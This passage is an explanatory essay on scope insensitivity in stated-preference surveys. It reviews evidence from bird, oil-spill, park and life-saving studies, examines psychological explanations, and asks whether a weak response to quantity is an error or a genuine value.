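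This evidence refutes the claim that offers never respond to scale. It is much weaker evidence of how strongly they respond, because this kind of test checks only whether people offer more for a larger quantity, as Carson acknowledges. The list also counts some studies with mixed results as showing a response. Some of these found a response with one question format but not with another, or between some quantities but not at the largest.

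Surveys about oil spills have a poorer record. Lopes and Kipperberg knew of only three earlier ones that had used an external test, and only one passed, a study of the BP spill in the Gulf of Mexico published in 2017. Three surveys are too few to show how often such tests fail, and Exxon funded one of the two that failed, the survey about response centers.

Carson also points out that offers vary widely from one good to another. People have offered less than a dollar to improve ten hazy winter days at the Grand Canyon, and $5,000 for an arthritis treatment. Where economists can also estimate a value from behavior, such as how far people travel to a park, the two estimates tend to agree, with a correlation between 0.83 and 0.98 across 616 comparisons. This is good evidence that the answers are not arbitrary. But in the formula $R=a\,q^b$, differences between kinds of good mostly affect the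 constant $a$. People could value arthritis treatment far above clear air and still ignore how many patients or days are involved, in which case $b$ would be close to 0.

### How much response is enough?

Diamond and other critics proposed a stricter standard, the adding-up test, which Desvousges, Mathews and Train took up again in 2012. Suppose one group offers $80 to save 2,000 birds. A second group is told that those birds are already safe and that everyone has already paid for them, and says how much more it would pay to save another 198,000. The two offers should add up to what a third group offers for all 200,000 at once. If the second group offers $8, an offer of $88 from the third group is consistent, and people place little value on the additional birds. If the second group offers $75, the third group should offer about $155, and an offer of $88 fails the test.

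This test is attractive because it doesn't require value to rise in proportion to quantity. But it does require a group that values the increment, and the bird survey had none, so Diamond had to make assumptions about people's preferences when he used that survey as an example. According to economists whom Carson cites, this amounts to assuming that people are indifferent between saving birds from oil and adding the same number of birds to the population. That assumption is doubtful, because people may care mostly about the oil.

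Desvousges, Mathews and Train concluded that almost no existing study had the data needed for their version of the test, which is the strictest. The exception was a 2009 study by David Chapman and others, which they judged to have failed. *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) replied that they had misread the study's scenarios and that the test could not be applied to that study either.

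Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible Responsiveness To Scope In Contingent Valuation*, accepts the adding-up test as a check on whether a survey measures what it should, but thinks it is a flawed measure of whether the response is large enough to matter. He proposes scope elasticity instead, which economists can calculate from ordinary external tests. This at least puts the argument in terms of size, but researchers must still decide what size is acceptable. In a 2017 review of surveys of nonuse value, Burrows and colleagues suggested a minimum of 0.2 or 0.5.

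Economic theory gives no basis for such a threshold. Amiran and Hagen showed in 2010 that preferences that meet all of economists' usual requirements can produce an elasticity as close to 0 as one likes. Whitehead therefore treats any elasticity reliably above 0 as plausible. A low elasticity might reflect a real belief that further birds add little, so it doesn't by itself prove that people are making a mistake. But a survey that passes a threshold as low as 0.2 still isn't safe for deriving value weights, because the value per unit would depend heavily on the quantity in the question.

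### Oil on the Norwegian coast

Lopes and Kipperberg show how much the answer can depend on the analysis. In April 2013, 1,400 Norwegians took a web survey about the Lofoten Islands, a scenic Arctic archipelago. Each read about one of four possible oil spills, the smallest soiling 5 kilometers of coast and the largest 400. They also saw a map and figures for the birds and seals that would die. They voted for or against an annual tax of a stated amount that would prevent the spill. From the votes, Lopes and Kipperberg estimated that households would pay 1,086 kroner a year to prevent the smallest spill, 1,418 and 1,639 for the two in between, and 1,869 for the largest.

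The estimates rise at every step, and the difference between the smallest and largest spills is statistically significant. Lopes and Kipperberg calculate an elasticity of 0.27 between those two, and an average of 0.18 across all six pairs of spills. They consider an elasticity of about 0.2 adequate. They suggest Norwegians may see Lofoten as so exceptional that any serious spill would ruin it.

The questionnaire described the spill as certain to happen within ten years unless the government acted, but respondents didn't believe it. On average they put the chance of the smallest spill at 54% and that of the largest at 27%. Someone who thinks a disaster unlikely has less reason to pay to prevent it, so this difference could hide some of the response to scale. When Lopes and Kipperberg adjusted for it, the estimates ran from 1,020 to 2,394 kroner and the elasticity between the extremes rose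 to 0.41. But a statistical method that assumes less about how offers are distributed gave an elasticity of only 0.08. Lopes and Kipperberg had also dropped about a quarter of the respondents because of the reasons those people gave for their votes, and including them weakened the response to scale.

These elasticities are not directly comparable with the ones given earlier for birds and wilderness. Lopes and Kipperberg use a midpoint formula, which divides each change by the average of the two values:

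$$E=\frac{(R_2-R_1)/(R_1+R_2)}{(q_2-q_1)/(q_1+q_2)}$$

The midpoint elasticity is nearly the same as the exponent $b$ in $R=a\,q^b$ for small changes, but noticeably higher for large changes with a weak response. The rise from 1,086 to 1,869 kroner has a midpoint elasticity of 0.27, but $b$ is only 0.12. Over a hundredfold increase in quantity, a midpoint elasticity of 0.2 requires offers to rise by only 49%, while an exponent of 0.2 requires a rise of 151%. A threshold of 0.2 is therefore hard to interpret without the formula and the range of quantities.

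The following table expresses all the main external comparisons in terms of the exponent $b$. The last column shows how many times more one unit is worth in the smaller case than in the larger.

| Comparison | Increase in quantity | Increase in offer | Exponent $b$ | Ratio of values per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Desvousges and colleagues | 100 times | 1.1 times | 0.02 | 91 |
| Birds, thinking aloud, as reanalyzed by Carson | 100 times | 2.0 times | 0.15 | 51 |
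| One wilderness area against all 57 | About 10 times | 2.8 times | 0.44 | 3.6 |
| Lofoten, Lopes and Kipperberg | 80 times | 1.7 times | 0.12 | 46 |
| Lofoten, adjusted for perceived chance of a spill | 80 times | 2.3 times | 0.19 | 34 |

The ratio for wilderness is low partly because the quantities were closer together. With the same exponent of 0.44, a hundredfold increase in quantity would give a ratio of about 7.6.

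In most studies, people offer to pay more for a larger quantity, but the increase is less than proportional. Economists disagree much less about this general pattern than about what causes it and whether it discredits the surveys. Carson concedes that some surveys produce flat offers, and the critics' own experiments sometimes show offers that rise with quantity.

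## Why do numbers move people so little?

Two people may each be willing to pay about $80 to save birds, whether the number saved is 2,000 or 200,000, but for different reasons. One may picture a single dying bird and never think about how many there are. The other may notice the number but only want to give a decent sum to a good cause, and $80 feels decent either way. Psychologists and economists have proposed several such explanations, which differ in how a person's reaction depends on the quantity. That relationship determines whether an analyst can still work out a value weight from the answers.

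### A typical image

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, suggest that people who read the bird survey imagine something like an exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and that their feeling about this image determines their offer. This is judgment by prototype, in which people judge a whole set by a typical member. The size of the set isn't part of the image, so it has little influence unless something draws attention to it.

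Much of the support for this idea comes from similar errors elsewhere. People judging statistical evidence pay too little attention to sample size. People rating an unpleasant experience, such as a painful medical procedure, largely ignore how long it lasted. Adding a period of milder pain at the end can even make them rate the whole experience as less bad, although it contains more pain. If people judge accidents the same way, adding ten bruised passengers to a crash with five serious injuries might weaken their reaction.

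When people do take the quantity into account, they seem to add it to their judgment instead of multiplying by it. Kahneman and Ritov told people, for example, that the dolphins in a coastal preserve had declined by 50%, and varied both the species and the size of the decline. Some respondents rated the importance of the problem, while others said how much of a $40 contribution they would divert to that species. On both measures, a larger decline raised the answer by about the same amount whether the species was popular or not.

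Additive reactions are a serious problem for value weights. Suppose the reaction to species $i$ is $R_i=A_i+s(q)$, where $A_i$ is the animal's appeal and $s(q)$ is the effect of the quantity. An analyst who measures how quickly reactions rise with quantity gets the same result for every species, because $s(q)$ is the same for all. People's preference for dolphins shows up only in $A_i$, which doesn't depend on how many dolphins are at stake. The experiment Kahneman and his coauthors described was unpublished at the time, but DeKay and McClelland had found a related pattern in 1996. Their respondents combined a species' attributes and its chance of survival additively when ranking conservation programs.

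A list of different things has no single typical member, and there is some evidence that people judge such a list by its most valuable item. Carson and others reported that people offered more to repair damage to two fish and two bird species off Los Angeles than to the fish alone, and took this as a response to scale. Kahneman and colleagues object that the fish were obscure, while the birds were the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon. People may have offered more because they value eagles rather than because more species were harmed.

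They also accept that people respond to a number they can easily recognize as high or low. In a study of chlorinated drinking water, an increase in annual deaths from 0.004 to 2.43 per 1,000 people raised offers from $3.78 to $15.23. People offered about four times as much money for about 600 times the risk, which gives an exponent $b$ of about 0.22. The difference between 20,000 and 200,000 birds is harder to appreciate for someone who sees only one of the figures.

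### Satisfaction from giving

Kahneman and Knetsch proposed in 1992 that people answer a willingness-to-pay question with what they would pay for moral satisfaction, often called a warm glow. Helping to save 2,000 birds may feel as good as helping to save 200,000. This would also explain why the order of questions matters so much. In a study by Kemp and Maxwell, people offered $85 for protection from oil spills off Alaska when asked about it alone. Other respondents first made an offer for environmental protection in general and then divided it up, and they gave only $0.29 to the same protection.

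If people are buying satisfaction, they should offer more for causes that are more satisfying to support. Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, tested this with 37 public issues, each summarized in a headline and a one-sentence solution. Each of 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum gave only one type of response: an offer to pay, a rating of political support, a rating of importance, or a rating of the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The issues' ranking by average offer correlated at 0.84 with their ranking by satisfaction.

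But the correlation with political support was also 0.84, and supporting a policy doesn't involve giving anything. The results therefore fit a more general explanation, that people express how much they like or dislike something on whatever response scale they are given. Kahneman favored this explanation by 1999. Nickerson (1995), in *Does Willingness to Pay Reflect the Purchase of Moral Satisfaction?*, criticized the original argument for warm glow. Correlations like these compare group averages and need not hold for individuals, although Kahneman and colleagues say that this problem did not affect their data.

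Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, ran 11 experiments whose results were generally inconsistent with warm glow, the moral satisfaction people get from giving. They also found little support for the ideas that people treat the question as a request for a contribution or have a fixed budget for each type of good. The explanation they favor is prominence, the tendency to judge by whichever features stand out. The economist Bishop (2018) points out that, even when people spend real money, question order also affects their offers for ordinary private goods, where moral satisfaction is an implausible motive.

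Economists have another common reply, which is that motives are irrelevant to value. If a household would really give up $80 to save birds, it values the program at $80, whether it cares about the birds or about feeling generous. This is a reasonable defense of the total, but it doesn't justify dividing the total by the number of birds. Suppose the offer consists of a fixed sum $g$ for the satisfaction and an amount $v$ for each bird:

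$$R=g+vq$$

If warm glow were the whole explanation, an analyst could subtract it by asking about two quantities. The bird survey's mean offers of $80 for 2,000 birds and $88 for 200,000 would then put $v$ at $8/198,000, or 0.004 cents per bird. Dividing $80 by 2,000 gives 4 cents, about a thousand times as much. But the $8 difference may be mostly noise, and if people are adding $s(q)$ to a typical image, the slope doesn't measure the value of a bird.

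### Feeling and calculation

Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, distinguish valuing by feeling from valuing by calculation. People who rely on feeling react strongly to the difference between nothing and something, but hardly at all to further increases, while people who calculate respond more steadily to quantity.

In one experiment, Hsee and Rottenstreich asked people what they would pay for either five or ten Madonna CDs. Beforehand, some participants had reported their feelings about emotional topics and others had solved arithmetic problems. The number of CDs had less effect on the offers of those who had reported their feelings. *Frozen by stress*, a study of stress and scale neglect, describes a better-known experiment about donations to save pandas. People who saw pictures of pandas would donate about as much to save one as to save four, but the number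 made more difference when the researchers represented the pandas in a plain form.

This influential theory has few recorded replication attempts. FORRT's atlas of replications lists only one for *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*, by Feldman and Tam in 2021, and classes the outcome as mixed. They repeated an experiment that compared music books with cash. As in the original, the monetary value of the gift mattered less for the music books, but this difference explained only about 1% of the variation in answers, compared with 2% in the original. The atlas lists no replication of the panda experiment.

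Rottenstreich and Hsee's 2001 companion experiment on probability replicated less well. People chose between $50 and a kiss from their favorite movie star, and they chose the kiss more often when they had a 1% chance of getting their choice than when they were certain to get it. This suggested that emotional outcomes make people less sensitive to probability. However, *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) reports that Many Labs 2, a large international replication project, found an effect in the opposite direction. That result weakens the broader idea that feelings are insensitive to numbers of every kind, but it doesn't refute the claim about quantities.

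In *System 1 Is Not Scope Insensitive*, Schley, de Langhe and Long (2020) say that several other researchers have found patterns like the one with the CDs. But they object that these studies typically compare just two quantities and assume that the value of nothing is zero, which is too little to establish the shape of the curve relating value to quantity. In seven studies of their own, they find that quick, intuitive judgment relies on rank order. Suppose a shopper compares tablets with 64, 128 and 256 gigabytes of storage. The middle tablet is halfway up by rank but only a third of the way up by capacity, so extra storage seems to matter less at the top of the range. If the middle tablet has 192 gigabytes instead, extra storage seems to matter more at the top.

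If this account is right, the curve depends on which cases people see together, so an analyst can't measure it once and apply it to every survey. The account is less informative about surveys in which each person sees only one case.

*Affective boundaries of scope insensitivity* (Chang and Pham, 2018) finds that people rely less on feeling when something is distant in time, space or social relation. They should therefore respond more to quantity when a cause is distant. The people who answered the bird survey were far from the oil ponds, yet they offered almost the same amount however many birds would be saved. Feeling therefore seems not to be the only reason people ignore quantity, although the image of an oil-soaked bird may have overcome the distance.

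### Diminishing sensitivity to lives

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) argue in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* that people respond less to an additional death when many others have died, much as they notice a newly lit candle less when a hundred are already burning. They call this psychophysical numbing. They cite an earlier experiment in which the perceived size of a war's death toll followed a power function with an exponent of 0.32, so a war that killed 100 times as many people would seem only about 4.4 times as large. When the researchers presented the same tolls as deaths per day, the exponent was 0.99, or almost exactly proportional, so the numbing evidently depends a good deal on the wording.

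Unlike the bird survey, their own experiments held the number of lives saved constant and varied the number at risk. If the perceived size of a disaster grows as the number of deaths raised to the power 0.32, cutting deaths from 2,000 to 1,000 should seem about 18 times as valuable as cutting them from 99,000 to 98,000, although both save 1,000 people. An interviewer could therefore change a value weight by mentioning a different number at risk, even if the number saved stayed the same.

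In the first experiment, 54 students played an official comparing government programs. Two of the programs would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students rated each refugee program against a transportation program and an employment program, but never against the other refugee program. They favored the refugee program more when it served the smaller camp. When the researchers later asked which camp it was better to save lives in, 44% chose the smaller one and 42% had no preference.

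In the second experiment, students rated the benefit of sending a water-purification plane that would keep about 1,500 people alive each day. Their average rating, on a scale from 0 to 8, was 6.46 when the plane went to a small camp and 4.54 when it went to a large one. They would send the plane to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large camps 59%.

The third experiment used something close to a matching question. Another 165 students said how many lives a new treatment would have to save each year to deserve a $10 million grant. About 65% demanded more lives when the disease was more common. Their median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000, so they implicitly valued a life at about $1,100 in the first case and $100 in the second. Another 28% gave the same number for every disease, and their median answer was 100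 lives, or $100,000 per life.

Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the first two experiments in five preregistered studies with 4,799 people. The water-plane experiment replicated both times, once with an effect slightly larger than the original and once with an effect less than half the original size. The effect reversed in all three repeats of the experiment that compared refugee programs with other programs, with people preferring to save the same number of lives in the larger camp. Both results involve the size of a refugee camp, so numbing can't be a fixed law about how people perceive lives. Ziano and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the difference, including how people compared the options, but don't settle on one.

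*Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* (Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler, 2026) reports a brain-imaging study in which 25 UK residents imagined being a government minister who could give up to £100,000 to each of 12 flood projects. For projects in Britain, they gave an average of £13,175 to save one person, £721 per person to save 32, and about £7 per person to save 10,812. The total given rose only about 5.8-fold from the smallest project to the largest, which corresponds to a power law with an exponent of about 0.19. The spending cap may have limited the largest amounts.

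The same participants then lay in a scanner and read 200 headlines about people at risk of death. As the number of British people at risk increased, activity fell in several brain regions and rose in none. When the people at risk were abroad, activity in many regions peaked at intermediate numbers. If this activity reflects strength of feeling, the participants gave more money to larger groups even though they felt less, so some calculation must have affected their decisions. However, brain activity is only a loose measure of feeling, and Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler advise caution about the spending results until larger studies replicate them.

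### Dollars without a fixed unit

Some of the difficulty may come from translating a reaction into a number. When psychologists ask people to rate the loudness of tones using any numbers they like, the psychologists often first play a standard tone and assign it a number, such as 10. Without this standard, some people use numbers around 5 and others around 500, even if the tones sound the same to them. Kahneman and colleagues argue that people who answer in dollars face the same problem, because nobody tells them what a typical case is worth.

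Their clearest evidence comes from an experiment on punitive damages, the extra money that American juries can award to punish a defendant. In 1998, Kahneman, Schkade and Cass Sunstein asked 899 adults eligible for jury service to judge companies described as having sold harmful products. Each person judged ten of 28 cases. One group rated how outrageous the company's behavior was, and a second rated how severely it should be punished, both on seven-point scales. A third group named an amount of damages.

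The groups ranked the cases similarly. The ranking by median award had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking by average punishment rating and 0.80 with the ranking by average outrage rating. But individuals gave very different dollar amounts. The table shows the percentage of variation in answers that came from differences between the cases, rather than from differences between people and other noise.

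| Answer | Original answers | Each person's answers converted to ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage rating | 29% | 42% |
| Punishment rating | 49% | 58% |
| Damages in dollars | 6% | 51% |

Taking logarithms of the dollar awards raised the 6% to 42%. The jurors broadly agreed on which cases were worse, but each seemed to have their own idea of what counts as a large award. Kahneman and colleagues also estimated how consistently simulated juries of 12 would rank the cases by dollar award, and the average correlation was only 0.42.

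This is a different kind of error from scale neglect. If person $j$ multiplies every answer by a personal constant $m_j$, the reaction becomes

$$R=m_j\,a\,q^b$$

The constant doesn't change the exponent $b$ or a person's value weights, since it cancels out when the analyst divides one of that person's answers by another. But a few people with very large constants can make group averages erratic, which may hide a real response to quantity when different people see different numbers. This probably helps explain why Carson found a clearer response to the number of birds after taking logarithms.

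But the constant may change from case to case. People call an eagle big and a subcompact car small because they compare each with others of its kind. A person who judges each case on its own could likewise use a different unit each time, and then the constants wouldn't cancel.

### Misunderstanding and disbelief

Survey researchers assume that people accept the number in the question. In the water-plane experiment, the plane would save about the same number of lives in every description, but when Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues checked, only 60% of the students had understood this. Another 23% thought the plane would save substantially more lives in the large camps, and 17% thought it would save more in the small ones. The researchers excluded the last group because its preference for small camps might have been a sensible response to a misunderstanding.

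Other people understand the description but don't believe it, as in the Norwegian oil-spill survey. In either case, the reaction depends on the quantity people have in mind. Suppose someone reads that a program will save 200,000 birds but expects it to save only 4,000. If they offer twice as much as they would to save 2,000, their offers are proportional to the number of birds they expect to save. An analyst who uses the stated quantities would calculate an exponent of 0.15 and conclude that this person neglects scale.

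Interviewers can investigate this error relatively easily by asking people what they expected to happen. It doesn't seem to explain most scale neglect. The exponent in the Norwegian survey was still low after Lopes and Kipperberg adjusted for disbelief. In the water-plane experiment, the students who expected to save more people in the large camps should have favored those camps, but the group that included them strongly preferred the small ones.

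### Which errors leave something to correct?

If people's answers follow a smooth curve, an analyst who knows the curve can work back from an answer to the quantity. With an exponent of 0.32, a reaction twice as strong corresponds to about 8.7 times the quantity, and a 1% error in the answer becomes an error of about 3% in the quantity. Answers that differ only because people use different units can also be corrected, for example by comparing each person's answers with that person's other answers. Both kinds of recalibration work because the original judgment still contains information about the number.

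The same calculation becomes useless as the curve flattens, as it did with the invented bird ratings. With an exponent of 0, people give the same answer whatever the quantity, so no formula can recover the quantity from their answer.

An analyst can check whether the answer format causes people's insensitivity to numbers by having them use it to rate something else. *The Risks We Dread* reports two experiments in which people rated their fear of a disease. They feared a disease that killed 100 people more than one that killed 10, but feared one that killed 1,000 about as much as one that killed 100. When they rated how large the numbers themselves were, they rated 1,000 well above 100. In the second experiment, they also said they would be more upset to lose 1,000 euros than 100. People could evidently distinguish 100 from 1,000 on a rating scale, so stretching the upper end of the scale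 wouldn't reveal a difference in fear.

Sometimes a number doesn't change people's answers because the question asks about something that doesn't depend on it. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein found that people wanted harsher punishment when a company caused more severe harm, but did not rate its behavior as more outrageous. This is sensible, because reckless behavior can be equally outrageous whether or not it badly injures someone. So outrage ratings, however they are adjusted, can't reveal how much weight people give to the severity of an injury.

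Making a case more moving may not help either. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026), a paper on how charts affect emotions, mentions a proposal to reduce numbing by removing references to the full size of a tragedy. This might increase donations, but a reaction to a case without its numbers can't be used to find the value of a unit.

When people have ignored the quantity, the interviewer needs a new judgment that takes it into account, and a reminder may not be enough to get one. In *Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers*, participants judged people who gave different amounts of help in eight short scenarios. Some first had to say how much good the person was doing for those in need. This did not reliably make their judgments more sensitive to the amount of help in any scenario, but in five it slightly improved their impression of the helpers, including those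 who had helped less.

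## Is a weak response to scale a mistake or a value?

An analyst who corrects a person's answers for scale neglect assumes that the person cares about quantity more than the answers show. But someone who offers about as much for 2,000 birds as for 200,000 may have understood both numbers and still think the extra birds matter little. Correcting their answers would then replace their values with the analyst's.

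### What ordinary preferences allow

For most goods, the more people already have, the less they value an extra unit. Economists model this by assuming convex preferences, meaning that people prefer a mixture of goods to a lot of one and little of another. Amiran and Hagen (2010), in *The scope trials*, prove that if preferences are strictly convex, the scope elasticity of willingness to pay lies between 0 and 1.

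The upper limit is the easier one to see. If $W(q)$ is the most a household would pay to save $q$ birds, the elasticity is

$$E=\frac{W'(q)}{W(q)/q}$$

The elasticity is the value of one more bird divided by the average value per bird so far. If each bird is worth less than the one before, one more bird is worth less than the average, so the elasticity is below 1.

The very low elasticities that Amiran and Hagen showed to be possible arise when preferences have a ceiling, so that no number of birds can raise a person's utility past a certain point while everything else stays the same. An invented household might have this curve:

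$$W(q)=88.1\times\frac{q}{q+202}$$

This household would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000, the same as the mean offers in the bird survey. It would pay half of its maximum for the first 202 birds. Its elasticity falls to 0.001 by 200,000 birds, but its behavior is consistent with consumer theory.

Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues (2021) explain in *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments* that an elasticity of 1 implies that money and the environmental good are perfect substitutes. An elasticity of 0 implies that they are perfect complements, like left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without more of the other. Amiran and Hagen conclude that a weak response is not enough reason to reject a survey, but that it isn't always acceptable either. They say it depends on how well things people can buy substitute for the good.

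Such low elasticities are possible but may not be common. Whitehead simulated elasticities for two simple kinds of willingness-to-pay function. In 95% of cases, the elasticity fell between 0.63 and 1.00 for one kind and between 0.18 and 0.97 for the other. The bird survey's 0.02 is far below both ranges.

### Ten parks in northern Canada

The best evidence that value can really diminish comes from a survey on national parks. Canada's parks agency wanted a park in each of the country's 39 natural regions, and ten regions still had none. Rollins and Lyke (1997), in *The Case for Diminishing Marginal Existence Values*, asked Canadians to vote on creating one, two, four or all ten of the missing parks in return for a one-time tax. Most of the parks would be so remote that few people would ever see them, and only 3% of those who voted in favor thought they might visit one.

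| Parks created | Estimated willingness to pay (Canadian dollars) | Value of each additional park |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $115 | $115 |
| 2 | $147 | $33 |
| 4 | $211 | $32 |
| 10 | $212 | $0.19 |

People responded clearly to the difference between one park and four, but a researcher who compared only four with ten would have concluded that they ignore the number of parks. Rollins and Lyke think this explains much of the disagreement among earlier surveys, which may have tested different parts of similar curves. If the curve is right, a government that already has four of the parks should value the fifth at 19 cents per household, not at $115.

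A telephone version of the survey gave $244 for four parks and $279 for ten. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that people may value the last six parks slightly more than the mail survey implies. Rollins and Lyke also checked whether people valued ten parks too little because only four came with detailed descriptions. People offered $216 for the ten parks if they had read all four descriptions and $218 if they had read none.

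Oddly, though, the estimates for one, two and four parks lie almost exactly on a straight line that starts at $82 for no parks and rises by $32 per park. We would expect this if people gave a fixed sum for supporting parks at all and valued each of the first four equally. Rollins and Lyke calculated the value of additional parks by subtracting one estimate from another, and never asked anyone what a second park would be worth once the first existed. So we can't tell from their data whether the first park itself was worth $115, or $32 plus $82 of satisfaction from supporting parks at all.

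Their suggestion that the bird survey, too, may have tested only the flat upper end of a curve is hard to accept. Even 200,000 deaths would have changed the flyway's population by only about 2%, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over so short a stretch. Even if a person's satisfaction rose with the logarithm of the bird population, so that each additional bird mattered less and less, saving 200,000 birds would still be worth about 100 times as much as saving 2,000. A curve could explain the flat offers only if the value of a bird depended on how many others the same program saves, rather than on how many birds there are.

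### Armstrong's smooth minimum

Stuart Armstrong defends weak responses to scale on different grounds. When he values two things, such as reducing poverty and reducing the risk of human extinction, he is often content to add them up and work on whichever has the greater effect. But he also values being generous and reading interesting books, and he would object to a plan that made him extremely generous and never let him read again. For values like these, he prefers a smooth minimum, which depends mostly on whichever value is doing worse. If $G$ and $R$ are the scores for generosity and reading, and both have equal weight, his formula is

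$$S=\frac{e^{-G}G+e^{-R}R}{e^{-G}+e^{-R}}$$

This is an average in which the lower score counts for much more.

| Generosity | Reading | Sum | Smooth minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5.000 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 1.003 |
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 1.001 |
| 9 | 2 | 11 | 2.006 |

Starting from 9 and 1, another point of reading doubles the result, while another point of generosity doesn't raise it. It lowers the result slightly, which is a flaw in this particular formula. A person with such preferences would seem to neglect the scale of whichever value was already well satisfied. They would also have no fixed value weight, because the exchange rate between generosity and reading would depend on how much of each they had.

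Armstrong thinks people's preferences are generally closer to smooth minimums than to sums. He expects most people to find a vicious totalitarian takeover bad even if longer lives or greater wealth made up for it in a calculation. He thinks the pattern also appears in people who say they are total utilitarians, who hold that the best world is the one with the most total well-being. Few people feel that $10^{36}$ people are a trillion times better than $10^{24}$. As the numbers grow, people become more willing to give up some of the total for other values.

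He accepts that there are arguments against ignoring scale when the beings already exist, but he holds that a person can consistently reject those arguments when deciding whether to create new beings. The distinction is plausible because if a rescuer saves 2,000 people out of 200,000, the other 198,000 die, whereas if nobody creates an additional 198,000 people, nobody has lost anything.

One of Armstrong's readers worried that if total utilitarianism is the correct moral theory, an AI built on people's actual preferences could waste most of the value of the future. Armstrong replied that he would defer to a moral theory if someone had compelling reasons for it, but thought this unlikely. Even if he is right, his defense doesn't cover most of the cases in valuation surveys, because the birds in the oil ponds and the drivers on the mountain road already exist.

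### The case for calling it an error

If people want to save birds for the birds' own sake, the ten-thousandth bird should count as much as the first, because a bird that drowns in oil loses its life however many others die with it. Diminishing value makes sense for umbrellas, because an owner needs each new one less. That reasoning doesn't apply to saving birds, because each rescue benefits a different bird.

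The exceptions are cases where people value something about a whole group, such as its survival or variety. Value can reasonably level off once that is secure. For example, the last hundred members of a species may matter more than a hundred members of a common one, and a country may want only a few examples of each landscape.

People also seem to apply diminishing value where it doesn't belong. In *Intuitions about declining marginal utility* (Greene and Baron, 2001), people judged distributions of money or life expectancy, and additional amounts raised their judgments by less and less. But when they judged distributions of utility ratings, they discounted the higher ratings to an equivalent degree. This counts the same effect twice, because the ratings already reflected the diminishing value of money or years. Suppose winning $1,000 adds 10 points to someone's well-being and winning another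 $1,000 adds only 6. The 6 already reflects how much less the second prize matters, so there is no reason to reduce it again.

Greene and Baron call this an overextension of a reasonable rule of thumb. A philosopher who gives priority to the worst off would disagree, at least about distributions between people, because on that view a point of well-being matters more when it goes to someone who has little. That reply is less persuasive for gambles, where Greene and Baron found a similar pattern.

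Dividing the question into parts also exposes a contradiction. Imagine that 200,000 birds die each year in 100 groups of ponds, with 2,000 birds in each. If a survey described each group to a different sample of households, and each sample offered $80, the offers would add up to $8,000. A survey about all 100 groups together would find an offer of $88. The birds are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how an official divided the ponds. Some of the difference may be reasonable, because a household that had really paid for 50 programs would have less money for the next. But it's hard to see why a bird's life should be worth 91 times more when each group of ponds is surveyed separately.

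### Three tests

To judge whether a respondent's weak response to scale is a mistake or a value, an analyst can check whether the respondent's valuations of the parts add up to their valuation of the whole, whether the judgment holds when they compare the cases side by side, and whether they endorse the pattern after seeing it.

The adding-up test is the most precise because it allows for diminishing value. The invented household with a ceiling of $88 would pass, since it would offer only $8 for the remaining birds once the first 2,000 were safe. Baron and Greene studied a simpler version, in which people offer less for two goods together than the sum of their offers for each alone. People can do this without error if one good partly replaces the other.

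When a respondent fails a scope test, we still don't know which answer is wrong, and a respondent who passes may not have thought carefully. In *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) could judge the size of the response in only three studies. Whitehead has disputed the data behind a later test of theirs.

Showing people both quantities side by side tests whether they stand by a judgment. When students in the Rwandan refugee experiment compared the two camps directly, 42% had no preference, so any of them who had favored the smaller camp in their ratings didn't stand by that preference. But 44% still chose the smaller camp. They may value the size of the camp itself, or they may be making a mistake that comparison doesn't remove. A comparison also doesn't show how large the response should be. Someone who raises an offer from $80 to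 $90 after noticing a hundredfold difference may only be trying to look consistent.

In the endorsement test, people explain or reconsider the pattern in their own answers. *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation* (Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues, 2001) reports a similar exercise with property owners in northern Wisconsin. In separate telephone interviews, 617 people said what they would pay for a smaller and a larger version of four environmental goods. One was an increase in the region's wolves from about 200 to either 300 or 800. The average offer was $42 for 300 wolves and $40 for 800, which looks like a clear case of scale neglect.

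The researchers then interviewed 30 of the respondents about their answers. One had offered $500 for 300 wolves and only $100 for 800, because they thought that so many wolves would anger the public and end up harming the wolves. This person had paid close attention to the number and considered 800 wolves a worse outcome than 300, so correcting their answer for scale neglect would be a mistake.

Another respondent offered $100 to protect water quality in a well-known chain of lakes and the same amount to protect all of the more than 2,300 lakes in two counties. The respondent explained that $100 was the most the family would ever give to such a program and had nothing to do with the cost of cleaning up a lake. This person endorses the $100 and would probably pay it, so the mistake would be the analyst's if the analyst divided it by the number of lakes to value each one.

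A third respondent offered $30 for 300 wolves and $75 for 800, but admitted to knowing almost nothing about wolves in the area. This answer moves in the expected direction and would pass an ordinary scope test, though it had very little thought behind it. Averages can be misleading in the same way. People offered an average of $107 for the chain of lakes and $260 for all the lakes, yet only 41% of them offered more for all the lakes than for the chain.

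Of the three tests, endorsement comes closest to showing what a person values, but it isn't stable. People disagree about which choices are rational, and in an experiment Slovic and Tversky published in 1974, some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A person's verdict may depend on whether the interviewer explains that every bird has a life to lose or that most goods have diminishing value.

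### Why behavior alone cannot settle it

More testing might seem to be the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why it can't be enough by itself. They describe a person with two components: a reward function $R$, which records what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behavior and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behavior, $\pi$, where

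$$p(R)=\pi$$

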